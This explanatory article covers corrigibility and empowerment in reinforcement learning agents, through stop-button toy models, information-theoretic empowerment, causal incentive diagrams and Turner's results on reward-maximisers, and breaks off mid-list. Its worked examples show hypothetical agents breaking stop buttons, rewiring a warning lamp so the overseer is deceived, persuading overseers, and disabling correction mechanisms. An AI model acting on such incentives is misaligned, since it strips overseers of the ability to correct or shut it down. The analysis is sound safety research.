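# Corrigibility and Empowerment in Reinforcement Learning Agents: Does Staying Correctable Require Control?

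## What do corrigibility and empowerment mean, and whose control is in question?

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction. A corrigible agent lets its overseer (the person entitled to correct it) retrain it, change its goals or switch it off, and does not resist or manipulate that person. Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures how much control a party has over what happens next. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots.

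Correcting an agent requires a channel through which the overseer's decision can change it, such as a stop button or a retraining step. A button can break, other people can sabotage it, and the agent may build machines that have no button. An agent responsible for keeping the channel working may need to monitor and manage much of its surroundings, and people would most want to be able to stop an agent with that much control. This raises the question of whether an agent that must stay correctable must also seek control. The answer depends largely on whose control is meant.

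### States, actions and rewards

Most of the formal work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each moment the world is in some *state*. The agent picks an *action*, the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a score called the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. A cleaning robot's policy might be to sweep if the floor is dirty and go to the charger if the battery is low.

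The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. Theorists therefore rank policies by *expected return*, the average over all possible runs weighted by their probabilities, and call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Real training only moves an agent toward an optimal policy, so results about optimal policies apply approximately to trained agents.

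Some papers use a utility function, which scores outcomes, where others use reward. The difference matters little here. Either one records what the designers managed to write down, which may differ from what they want, and correction exists for the cases where it does.

### What a corrigible agent does

Most later work starts from the account in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which informally describes a corrigible agent as meeting four conditions. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, so any agents it builds must be corrigible too.

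To get something they could prove theorems about, they shrank the problem to one button and three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a second one that favours shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function that meets five desiderata:

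1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the press about.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent maximise the utility function for normal operation.

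The agent must not cause the shutdown button to be pressed, because an agent that gains from shutdown but cannot reach the button might do damage on purpose so that alarmed programmers press it. In 2015 the four researchers knew of no function that met all five conditions. Nayebi (2026) restates the same five as the definition of corrigibility.

Both lists combine two requirements. *Tolerating correction* means not resisting a correction when it comes. *Preserving correctability* means acting to keep the correction channel working, including against threats the agent had no part in creating. An agent can tolerate correction by doing nothing, but preserving correctability takes effort, resources and sometimes foresight. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly distinguishes not interfering with correction from a stronger form of corrigibility in which the agent actively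 cooperates.

An agent can be willing to shut down and still leave people unable to stop the machines it has built, as an example from Soares and colleagues shows. An agent starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. With some extra time and computing power, it could write that software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Under one version of utility indifference, a design in which the agent expects the same value whether or not the overseer corrects it, the agent itself will stop on command but will not spend even the smallest amount of extra time or computing power to make the machinery stop too. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models shutdown with one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for whether the whole system, including sub-agents, actually shuts down. The model can therefore represent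 an agent that decides to obey but fails to shut the system down because it has already built machines it cannot stop.

The duty to repair a broken button appears only in the informal description. None of the five desiderata seems to require it, so an agent could apparently satisfy all of them and still leave a storm-damaged button unrepaired. This duty also raises the most serious worry about control, because repairing and guarding things requires some power over them. Soares and colleagues recognised the difficulty but left open how much time and effort an agent should spend to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They did rule out "at all costs", because an agent under that instruction might use large amounts of resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked.

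Shutdown stands here for correction in general. *Corrigibility* treats the shutdown button as a toy model, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces later text from the same institute, expresses some regret about that choice. It describes the underlying problem as how to design an agent that incorporates one more yes-or-no answer from people into its preferences, without disabling the mechanism that receives the answer or manipulating people into giving the easy one.

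### A task and a stop button

Most of the arguments in the following sections can use one small example. An agent gets a reward of 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if it is stopped. The overseer presses a stop button with probability 0.4 before the agent can finish. The agent can break the button first, which always prevents the stop but reduces its reward by 1.

- If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
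- If it breaks the button, it expects 10 − 1 = 9.

An ordinary agent, meaning one that maximises expected return, breaks the button. It doesn't need to fear shutdown or be hostile to the overseer, because breaking the button raises its expected return whenever the reward lost by doing so is less than 4. Soares and colleagues analyse an action of the same general form, which scores worse on the normal task but makes shutdown less likely.

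The 10 is the agent's own score. An overseer who presses stop may have good reasons to think the finished task would be worthless or harmful, but the agent's sum doesn't include them. The example also fixes the probability of a press at 0.4 regardless of how the agent behaves, so covering persuasion and deception would require a richer model.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

In their 2005 conference paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single measure of which situations very different creatures should prefer. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and in each case having more of it gives the creature more options. They summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

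Counting the available actions does not capture this, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They turned instead to Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Suppose that a sender transmits a signal through a noisy line. The *mutual information* between the signal sent and the signal received is the amount, in bits, that the second reveals about the first on average. It depends on how often the sender uses each signal. The *channel capacity* is the greatest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, so it depends on the line alone. For empowerment, the input is a sequence of actions, the output is what the agent senses some steps later, and the environment plays the part of the line:

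$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S),\qquad I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s}p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}$$

Here *p(a)* is the probability of choosing the action sequence *a*, and *p(s | a)* is the probability that *a* leads to the sensor reading *s*. The fraction compares how likely *s* is after *a* with how likely it is overall. If the choice of actions doesn't affect how likely *s* is, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

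If an agent has four actions with four distinct outcomes and chooses among the actions evenly, each outcome is certain after its own action and has probability 1/4 overall. Every fraction then equals 4, and the empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four actions lead to one outcome, every fraction equals 1 and the empowerment is 0. If they lead to two outcomes, it is 1 bit. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the general rule that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In a grid maze where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, its empowerment for one move in the open is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the steps, so the agent can reach only three cells and its empowerment drops to about 1.6 bits.

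Randomness lowers empowerment, even when many outcomes are possible. If an agent has four actions that each trigger one of a thousand events at random, and the odds are the same for every action, its empowerment is 0 bits.

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) illustrates this with the example of a cliff. An agent that seeks empowerment may like to stand where it could jump, but not jump, because the fall would leave it with fewer options. An agent can also have a lot of empowerment without seeking any. Empowerment becomes a goal only if a designer makes it one or if it serves some other goal.

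In the original version, the channel ends at the agent's own sensors, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, although a neurosurgeon might notice it. Later work, such as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), often ends the channel at the state of the world instead. Both versions count outcomes regardless of their value, so four bad outcomes give the same 2 bits as four good ones. Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that empowerment can miss important facts about control beyond the agent's immediate neighbourhood, and develops a separate measure, POWER, based on how much reward an agent can obtain from a state.

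### Three kinds of control

The channel in the formula can begin with one party and end with another. Salge and Polani modeled a robot and a human together and defined three channel capacities: from the robot's actions to the robot's sensors, from the human's actions to the human's sensors, and from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. With some adjustment, these match the agent's control over its environment, the human's control over the world, and the human's control over the agent, which arguments about corrigibility tend to conflate.

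The running example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the agent can work or idle, and the overseer can decide whether to press stop and can also open one of four doors. The capacities in bits are then as follows.

| Kind of control | The channel runs from | to | Button works | Button broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent over environment | working or idling | whether the task gets finished | 0.41 | 1 |
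| Human over agent | pressing or not pressing | whether the agent stops | 1 | 0 |
| Human over world | pressing or not, and the choice of door | the task's outcome and the open door | 3 | 2 |

The first row treats the overseer as part of the agent's environment. While the button is intact, idling never finishes the task, and working finishes it only 60 per cent of the time. The possibility of a press acts as noise on the agent's channel and reduces its capacity from 1 bit to about 0.41 bits. Breaking the button removes the noise. The last row assumes that the agent is working, because the human's options depend on what the agent does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explicitly defines human empowerment relative to a given policy for the robot.

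The question "Does corrigibility imply empowerment?" has a different meaning for each row of the table. For the agent's control over its environment, the question is whether a correctable agent must have or seek wide influence over its surroundings. If the agent only has to tolerate correction, the answer appears to be no. The agent that leaves the button alone has the lower figure in the table, and an agent whose every action leads to the same outcome could not resist correction. A drive for empowerment may even work against tolerance. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever it comes too close to a person. The robot's empowerment drops to zero inside that zone, so a robot that maximised its own empowerment would have a reason to keep away. The answer is less clear if the agent must preserve its correctability, because guarding a button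 against storms and saboteurs takes some capacity to act, and it is not obvious how much would be enough.

If "control" means the human's control over the agent, staying correctable requires it almost by definition. If the overseer can correct the agent, pressing the button must lead to different behaviour from not pressing it, so the channel capacity from the overseer's choice to the agent's behaviour is above zero. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), a proposal to train AI models towards corrigibility and nothing else, uses "empower" in this sense when it describes an agent that acts to empower its principal, meaning its overseer, to correct its flaws. Turner goes further and proposes a channel capacity as a measure of correctability.

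For correction, such a channel has to reach the agent's behaviour. The capacity that Salge and Polani define stops at the robot's sensors, so a robot that saw every gesture and ignored them all could still score well. Even a channel that reaches behaviour doesn't guarantee corrigibility, because capacity measures what the overseer could do. An agent that talks the overseer out of pressing the button leaves the full 1 bit in place. That influence runs along a fourth channel, from the agent to the human. *AvE* (2020) recounts that game researchers had already used this channel in designing artificial companions for players.

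The human's control over the world is also a separate matter. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains a robot to increase it directly, so that the robot can help without first working out what the person wants. In a simulation by Salge and Polani, a robot raises a person's empowerment by standing in a laser beam that blocks the person's way but does not harm the robot. Neither robot has to be correctable to do this. In the example with the doors, an agent that locked three of the four would cut the overseer's control over the world from 3 bits to 1 but leave the stop button working. An agent that broke the button and then built twelve more doors would raise that control from 3 bits to 4, but the overseer could no longer stop the agent.

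## How do an agent's actions and the facts around it depend on each other?

Empowerment and correctability both concern what would happen under different choices. A record of what did happen is not enough to determine this, so researchers who study the incentives of AI agents use causal models, which represent what each fact depends on.

### The stop button as a causal model

A *structural causal model*, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it, consists of variables and equations. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, build their theory of incentives on it. The *exogenous* variables carry all the chance in the model and have no causes inside it. Each remaining variable has an equation that computes its value from its causes. In the stop-button example, the only exogenous variable is whether the overseer has a reason to stop the agent, which has probability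 0.4. Four equations do the rest:

- *Press* is yes if the overseer has a reason to stop the agent, and otherwise no.
- *Break* is yes or no, according to the agent's policy.
- *Halt* is yes if Press is yes and Break is no, and otherwise no.
- *Reward* is 10 if Halt is no and 0 if Halt is yes, minus 1 if Break is yes.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. The intervention do(Press = yes) replaces the equation for Press with the constant "yes" and leaves every other equation unchanged. This affects Halt and Reward, which depend on Press, but not the causes of Press, so forcing the button down does not give the overseer a reason to stop the agent. The value a variable takes under an intervention is its *potential outcome*.

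Suppose that on one run the overseer has no reason to stop the agent, the agent leaves the button alone, and it finishes with a reward of 10. To find out what a press would have done on that run, we keep the exogenous variable at the same value, replace the equation for Press with Press = yes, and recompute. Halt becomes yes and Reward becomes 0. If the agent had broken the button, the same intervention would have left Halt at no and Reward at 9.

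A corrigible agent's behaviour depends on a fact in its environment, since Halt takes one value under do(Press = yes) and another under do(Press = no). *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes controllability as a causal effect of the overseer's instructions on the agent's actions. Empowerment involves the reverse dependence, of the environment on the agent's behaviour. An agent can have either property without the other, since a robot shut in an empty room may stop on command but influence almost nothing, while a demolition machine running a fixed program may flatten a street without responding to anyone.

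Max Harms, who argues for making corrigibility an AI model's only goal, uses this kind of dependence to define an action's consequences as the parts of reality that depend counterfactually on the action, in expectation. His formula for power uses a similar idea. On the run just described, breaking the button would have carried a penalty of 1 and prevented nothing, because no press was coming. In expectation, meaning averaged over runs, breaking it lowers the probability of a halt from 0.4 to 0, so the overseer's loss of control is a consequence even on runs with no press. Harms also counts doing nothing as an action, so leaving a storm-damaged button unrepaired has consequences too.

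### Why one run cannot show that people can turn an agent off

Two agents can each have an intact button that only sends a signal, yet respond to it differently. One halts when the signal comes, while the other has no rule for the signal and always carries on. On the 60 per cent of runs without a press, they produce exactly the same sequence of events and earn the same reward, so those runs don't show which agent people can turn off. "We can turn it off" is a claim about what would happen if we wanted the agent off, so it covers runs that did not take place.

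The overseer wants pressing the off button to make the agent halt, but a single run shows only that the press and the halt occurred together. For example, if a timer switches the agent off at noon and the overseer happens to press the button at noon, the agent would have halted anyway.

This becomes a practical problem when designers try to write correctability into an agent's goals by ranking *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions. A natural ranking puts runs without a press first, runs with a press and a halt second, and runs with a press and no halt last. An agent that maximises this ranking will halt if the overseer presses. It will also try to prevent the press, by persuasion or force, because runs without a press rank higher. Swapping the top two gives the agent a reason to provoke a press instead.

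A fair objection to this argument is that a sufficiently detailed history of the world includes the agent's program, and anyone who has the program can work out what it would have done after a press. One could then score histories with an obedient program above the rest, and the result would still be a ranking of histories. That seems right, but scoring now involves running the program on inputs it never received, so the scoring rule still depends on a counterfactual. It is also unclear how an agent would pursue a high score. If the best history is one in which the machine runs a simple rule, "halt when pressed", then an agent that searches through all possible rules and selects that one is a different program with a different history.

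### Incentives to respond and incentives to control

Whether an agent *would* depend on the press is partly a matter of what it gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues study this with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, and at least one is its utility, which here is the reward. The decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, and the researchers look for what all the optimal policies have in common.

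A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one setting of the exogenous variables:

$$D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon)$$

Here *D(ε)* is the decision the agent makes when the exogenous variables have the values *ε*, and *Dₓ(ε)* is the decision it would make with the same values after the intervention do(X = x).

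The graph alone shows whether a response incentive on X is possible, meaning that some set of equations for the graph would produce one. The first step is to delete the arrow from an observation to the decision if the observation, given the decision and everything else the agent sees, can give the agent no further information about the utility that the decision affects. A response incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains after all such arrows are deleted.

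An *instrumental control incentive* concerns the opposite direction. The agent has one on X if it can affect its utility by way of X. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, and Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain these with a lecturer who may put a lecture online. One can ask how the students would do in the test if attendance fell as though the lecture were online, although it was not. The question isolates the effect that passes through attendance. In the same way, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision *d*,

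$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}]\neq \mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

where *pa* is what the agent observes, *U* is its utility, and *U* with the subscript *X_d* is the utility it would get if X alone behaved as though the agent had chosen *d*. The graphical criterion is simpler than the one for responses: there must be a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

In the running example, the best policy is to break the button, for an expected reward of 9. If Halt alone behaved as though the agent had left the button intact, while the agent still lost 1 for breaking it, the expected reward would be 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Since 5 differs from 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on Halt. If breaking the button reduced the reward by 5 instead of 1, the agent would do better to leave it alone. The incentive would remain, though, because the agent would get 10 instead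 of 6 if it could prevent the halt without losing any reward. An agent can therefore have an incentive to control something and never act on it, and the graph does not show how strong the incentive is.

It is quite possible to have an incentive to respond without an incentive to control. Let the button only send a signal again, and let the agent choose after the signal whether to carry on or halt. Suppose its reward is 10 for carrying on without a press, 5 for halting after a press and 0 in the other two cases. The graph is

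$$\text{press}\to\text{decision}\to\text{reward},\qquad \text{press}\to\text{reward}$$

The best policy is to halt exactly when the overseer presses the button, so there is a response incentive on the press. No arrow leads from the decision to the press, so there is no control incentive on the press. The only control incentive is on the reward. The table compares this graph with two similar graphs.

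| Situation | Arrows | Graph allows a response incentive on the press | Graph allows a control incentive on the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides after the press, and only finishing the task pays | press → decision → reward | no | no |
| Agent decides after the press, and the press changes what pays | press → decision → reward; press → reward | yes | no |
| Agent acts before the press and can influence it | decision → press → reward | no | yes |

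An agent rewarded only for finishing its task has no reason to heed the signal, because the signal carries no information about its reward. Everitt and colleagues say that an incentive to respond to a shutdown button may be desirable for safety. They find the same kind of incentive worrying in their example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which school a student attended, and the predictor uses the school, so every optimal predictor responds to race. The predictor has no incentive to control race, because its prediction cannot affect race.

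The separation in the middle row holds for a single press but may not hold across several. These graphs contain no loops, so no variable can be both a cause and an effect of the same decision, and no single press can carry both incentives. But a working agent faces more than one press, and with the rewards above, each press lowers its reward by 5, the difference between finishing and halting. If its actions today can influence the overseer tomorrow, it may obey today's press and still have an incentive to prevent tomorrow's. The arrow from press to reward gives the agent its reason to obey and a reason to influence later presses, so deleting that arrow from this small graph removes both reasons.

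An agent may also heed a button press because the press is evidence. If the overseer presses the button because of a danger that would reduce the agent's reward, the press is informative even though the reward doesn't depend directly on the button. The criterion shows that this response incentive is fragile, because it disappears once the agent can see the danger for itself and the press adds no information.

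A response incentive is weaker than obedience. The definition requires only that the decision change, so an agent that works faster after every press satisfies it. The control criterion ignores side effects, such as an agent knocking the button off the wall on its way to the charger without gaining anything by it. Carey adds a third notion, the *impact incentive*, which covers both useful influence and side effects. Everitt and colleagues note that their results cover only a single decision and require the analyst to know the causal structure already. The middle row has no control incentive only on the assumption that the agent's actions cannot affect the press. If the agent found a way to talk to the overseer, the graph would be wrong.

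### Measuring the two directions

The graphs show whether a dependence is possible. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures the amount of dependence in bits. The paper defines an agent's *plasticity* as its capacity to be influenced by what it observes, and compares this with the agent's empowerment.

The setup makes few assumptions and includes no rewards. The agent and its environment take turns, with the agent choosing from a finite set of actions and the environment producing one of a finite set of observations. The agent is any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and the environment is any rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation. Because the two definitions have the same form, one can swap the roles and ask how empowered the environment is.

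Mutual information has the same value in both directions, so it cannot separate influence on the agent from influence by it. Abel and colleagues start instead from *directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. If each action comes just before the observation with the same number, the directed information from observations to actions over *n* steps is

$$I(O_{1:n}\hookrightarrow A_{1:n})=\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};A_i\mid A_{1:i-1})$$

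Each term is the number of bits that the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what earlier actions reveal. Abel and colleagues generalise this quantity to any window of time. An agent's plasticity, relative to a set of environments, is the largest value the quantity takes across that set. Its empowerment is the same quantity measured from actions to observations, maximised over a set of agents. With one agent and one environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If the environment is another poker player, the agent's plasticity is that player's influence over the agent.

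The main theorem puts a ceiling on the sum. The mutual information between a stretch of actions and a stretch of observations, given what came before, splits exactly into the two directed flows, and it cannot exceed what either stretch is able to carry. So for any agent and environment,

$$\text{empowerment}+\text{plasticity}\le \min\{n_O\log_2|\mathcal{O}|,\; n_A\log_2|\mathcal{A}|\}$$

where *n_O* and *n_A* are the numbers of observations and actions in the two stretches, and the bars give the number of possible signals of each type. (The paper prints the difference between the endpoints of each stretch, which is one less than the number of steps.) At the extremes, an agent whose plasticity reaches the ceiling has no empowerment over that stretch, and the reverse also holds.

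Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin flip determines the light, so the mouse has much to learn from the light but no control over it. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new by seeing it. In the rooms between, the light depends partly on the lever and partly on chance.

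An agent that determined everything it sensed, including the state of its own stop signal, could not receive the overseer's decision. This extreme case is some reason to think that a correctable agent must give up control, but it does not show that this is true in general. Correction by signal also requires some plasticity, because if plasticity is zero in every environment, no signal will change the agent's actions.

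Except at the extremes, the theorem implies very little about correctability. One reason is that a stop signal carries little information. A machine that chooses between two actions at each of a hundred steps has a ceiling of up to 100 bits. A button press that may come after any one of those steps, or never, carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The machine could therefore obey the button completely and still have more than 93 bits of the ceiling free.

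Plasticity also measures influence from any source. An agent is highly plastic if it learns to move away whenever it sees the overseer reach for the button, or if it takes orders from a saboteur.

A further reason is that the theorem applies to one particular agent in one particular environment, so it limits only the influence the agent does exert. Klyubin's original measure concerns the influence the agent *could* exert, and there the bound can fail. For example, a robot might move left or right ten times. After each move, it sees where it went and hears the overseer call out the next direction, chosen by a fair coin toss. The ceiling on plasticity plus empowerment is 10 bits. If the robot makes a fixed first move and then always obeys, it has 9 bits of plasticity and no empowerment in the theorem's sense, because the information in its moves comes from the overseer. But a different policy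 could control the same robot, and the best one would give it the full 10 bits of empowerment. An obedient robot can therefore still have a lot of potential control, and in this case its plasticity and potential empowerment total 19 bits, well over the ceiling.

Plasticity can miss an agent's correctability when corrections are rare. In a deterministic environment every agent has zero plasticity, since nothing it observes could have been otherwise. If the overseer is certain never to press the stop button, even an agent that would halt instantly has 0 bits of plasticity with respect to the button. The same agent has about 0.97 bits if the overseer presses with probability 0.4, and 1 bit if the probability is 0.5. Taking the maximum over a set of environments that includes an unpredictable overseer fixes this problem. Another limitation is that retraining changes the agent's policy, whereas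 plasticity as defined measures the effect of observations on actions. Abel and colleagues suggest variants that measure the effect on policies or internal states, and expect the theory to carry over largely unchanged.

They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By that definition, a correctable agent would need some empowerment, but any amount above zero would be enough.

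### Mistaking correlation for control

The obedient robot shows that directed information can differ from causal effect. Its empowerment over the ten moves is zero, but it would go left if someone seized its motors and forced it to. Directed information is calculated from the probabilities of what the agent and environment do without interference, and an intervention overrides the behavior of one of them. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026), a note on a seminar by Abel, includes the question of whether the asymmetry between plasticity and empowerment could reveal causal direction. Abel and colleagues leave a full causal account to later work.

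Conditioning on a fact means considering only the cases where it is true, while intervening means making it true. The two often lead to different results, and an agent that confuses them will overestimate its control.

Suppose the agent can no longer reach the stop button, and smoke fills the workshop on 40 per cent of runs. When there is smoke, a sensor turns a lamp from green to red, and the overseer, who can see the smoke, presses stop. In the agent's logs, nobody has ever pressed stop while the lamp was green. The agent can rewire the lamp to stay green, but doing so reduces its reward by 1.

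- If the agent conditions on a green lamp, it puts the probability of a press at 0 and expects 10 − 1 = 9.
- If it intervenes in its causal model and sets the lamp to green, the probability of a press stays at 0.4 and it expects 6 − 1 = 5.
- If it leaves the lamp alone, it expects 6.

The agent that conditions will rewire the lamp and lose by it. It has treated a sign of being left alone as a means of being left alone. (In discussions of shutdown designs, acting for the sake of the good news that an action brings goes by the name "managing the news".)

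A second workshop differs only in that the overseer sits in another building, cannot see the smoke and relies on the lamp. The logs would be identical to the first workshop's, so no statistical analysis of them can tell the two apart. In the second workshop, however, rewiring the lamp works, so the agent earns 9 and the overseer can no longer stop it. Two models with the same probabilities can therefore give an agent different incentives, which is why Everitt and colleagues insist that the arrows in their diagrams stand for causes. A better understanding of causes does not make the agent safer. It would save the agent from a pointless act in the first workshop but show it how to deceive the overseer in the second.

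An agent that learns by trial and error can resolve the confusion by rewiring the lamp a few times and seeing whether the presses stop. This works only for actions the agent is willing to try.

### Actions an agent knows it will not take

Every calculation so far has treated the agent's decision as a variable that someone outside the model can set to any value. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world cannot take that outside view. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the resulting difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should obviously take the ten.

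If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain it will take the ten, it must still work out what would happen if it took the five in order to compare its options. It can't do this by conditioning, because the probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action, and this is 0/0 for an action the agent is sure not to take. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) had already described the problem in a related theory, and left open whether there is a satisfactory way to reason about such logically impossible cases.

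Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities to judge what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the five yields more than taking the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. A proof of the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0" would therefore make it take the five.

1. Suppose that the statement has a proof. The agent, given enough time, finds it and takes the five.
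2. The first half of the statement is then true, because the agent took the five and got 5.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true, and the agent did not take the ten.
4. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove this much.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself.

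The statement therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five. It has made no logical error, and thinking for longer does not help. An agent that used this method to decide whether to break a stop button could fail in the same way. It could prove that leaving the button alone was worthless, only because it was going to break the button.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reports a remedy proposed in earlier work, in which the agent must be ready to defy any proof that it will take a given action. Another proposal is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, which avoids the division by zero but may still produce absurd answers. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that nearly always goes left reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be disastrous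 and goes left.

Forcing the agent to take each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, lets it learn from experience what the actions lead to. Demski and Garrabrant think this solves many cases but not all, because a random act can have different results from a settled habit. For example, a guard who steals once on a freak impulse may escape blame, but a guard known to steal habitually will not get the job. In 2019 they considered the general question unsolved, and noted that people seem to take the ten dollars easily. Forced exploration also creates a problem for a stop button, because an agent that must sometimes try every action must sometimes break the button.

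## Why do reward-maximising agents tend to avoid correction?

The agent in the stop-button example breaks the button because doing so gives it a higher expected reward. Alex Turner, whose thesis develops the measure POWER, asked how often this would be true if we knew nothing about the agent's reward. He worked out the answer by hand for an environment with three places, and he and several colleagues proved theorems about a much larger class of environments.

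### Three places to end up

The agent starts in place B and has ten time steps. At each step it can move between A, B and C or stay where it is, and its reward depends only on its location at the last step. After the first step, the overseer corrects the agent by replacing its policy with one that goes to A and stays there. The agent can avoid this only by using its first step to disable the correction mechanism, which leaves it free to move for the remaining nine steps.

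The agent knows all of this in advance, so it is choosing between two rewards:

$$\text{accept correction: } R(A)\qquad\qquad \text{disable: } \max\{R(A),R(B),R(C)\}$$

The largest of three rewards is never smaller than any one of them, so disabling is never worse. If no two places have the same reward, the three can be ranked in six ways.

| Rankings, best place first | Ends in, if corrected | Ends in, if it disables | Better choice |
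|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ACB | A | A | tie |
| BAC, BCA | A | B | disable |
| CAB, CBA | A | C | disable |

Disabling the correction mechanism is strictly better under four of the six rankings. Under the other two, the agent gets the same reward either way, so it might or might not disable the mechanism. Turner calls an agent *weakly corrigible* if at least one of its optimal policies leaves the mechanism alone, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do. This agent is weakly corrigible under two rankings and strictly corrigible under none. Even under those two, correction changes nothing, because the agent would have gone to A anyway. With *n* places instead of three, accepting correction is optimal under only 1/*n* of the rankings.

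If the reward also depends on whether the correction took place, there are four outcomes to rank: A after correction, and A, B or C without it. Accepting correction is strictly best only when A after correction ranks first, which is true of a quarter of the rankings, or 1/(*n* + 1) of them with *n* places instead of three.

### What the claim of incoherence covers

So far the overseer could offer only one correction. In practice, people want to keep the choice open because they may later learn that B was the right place after all. Turner therefore asks for an agent that accepts correction to A, B or C, whichever the overseer picks.

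If the reward depends only on the place, no agent strictly accepts all three corrections. To strictly accept the correction to A, an agent would need *R(A)* to be greater than the maximum of *R(A)*, *R(B)* and *R(C)*, which is impossible. An agent weakly accepts all three only if each reward is at least as large as the maximum, so the three must be equal. Such an agent accepts any correction, but it also has no reason to do anything else, or to leave the correction mechanism alone rather than disable it.

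If the reward also depends on the correction, designers can rank every corrected outcome above every uncorrected one, and the agent will then strictly prefer to accept all three corrections. But the same ranking can cause problems when the world changes. Suppose the overseer would normally leave the agent alone, but the agent can persuade the overseer to correct it. The agent will do so, because corrected outcomes still rank higher. Rankings of whole trajectories failed in the same way when a trajectory with a press ranked highest.

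Turner describes this as a clash with the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) theorem. Under that theorem, anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms chooses as though maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent is "coherent" here if it has one fixed ranking of final states and of lotteries over them. Turner shows that no such agent can both strictly accept every correction in the first world and refrain from seeking corrections in the second. This doesn't imply that a corrigible agent must be irrational in some broader sense.

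The result depends on several assumptions, and *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, an online discussion of Turner's argument, tests most of them.

- **One environment.** Turner says he has shown the result only for this one. A participant offers a similar argument about a corridor with a switch marked L and R, where the agent should walk left or right as the switch directs. If the overseer keeps flipping the switch, the agent passes the same spot again and again. No fixed score for positions alone can make both directions an improvement.
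- **Only the final state counts.** One participant objects that the proof fails if the reward can score the whole trajectory. Turner doubts that adding up rewards over ten steps would help much, but accepts that designers could then penalise the act of disabling. He regards this as a hacky prohibition. It would presumably cover only the kinds of interference that the designers had thought of.
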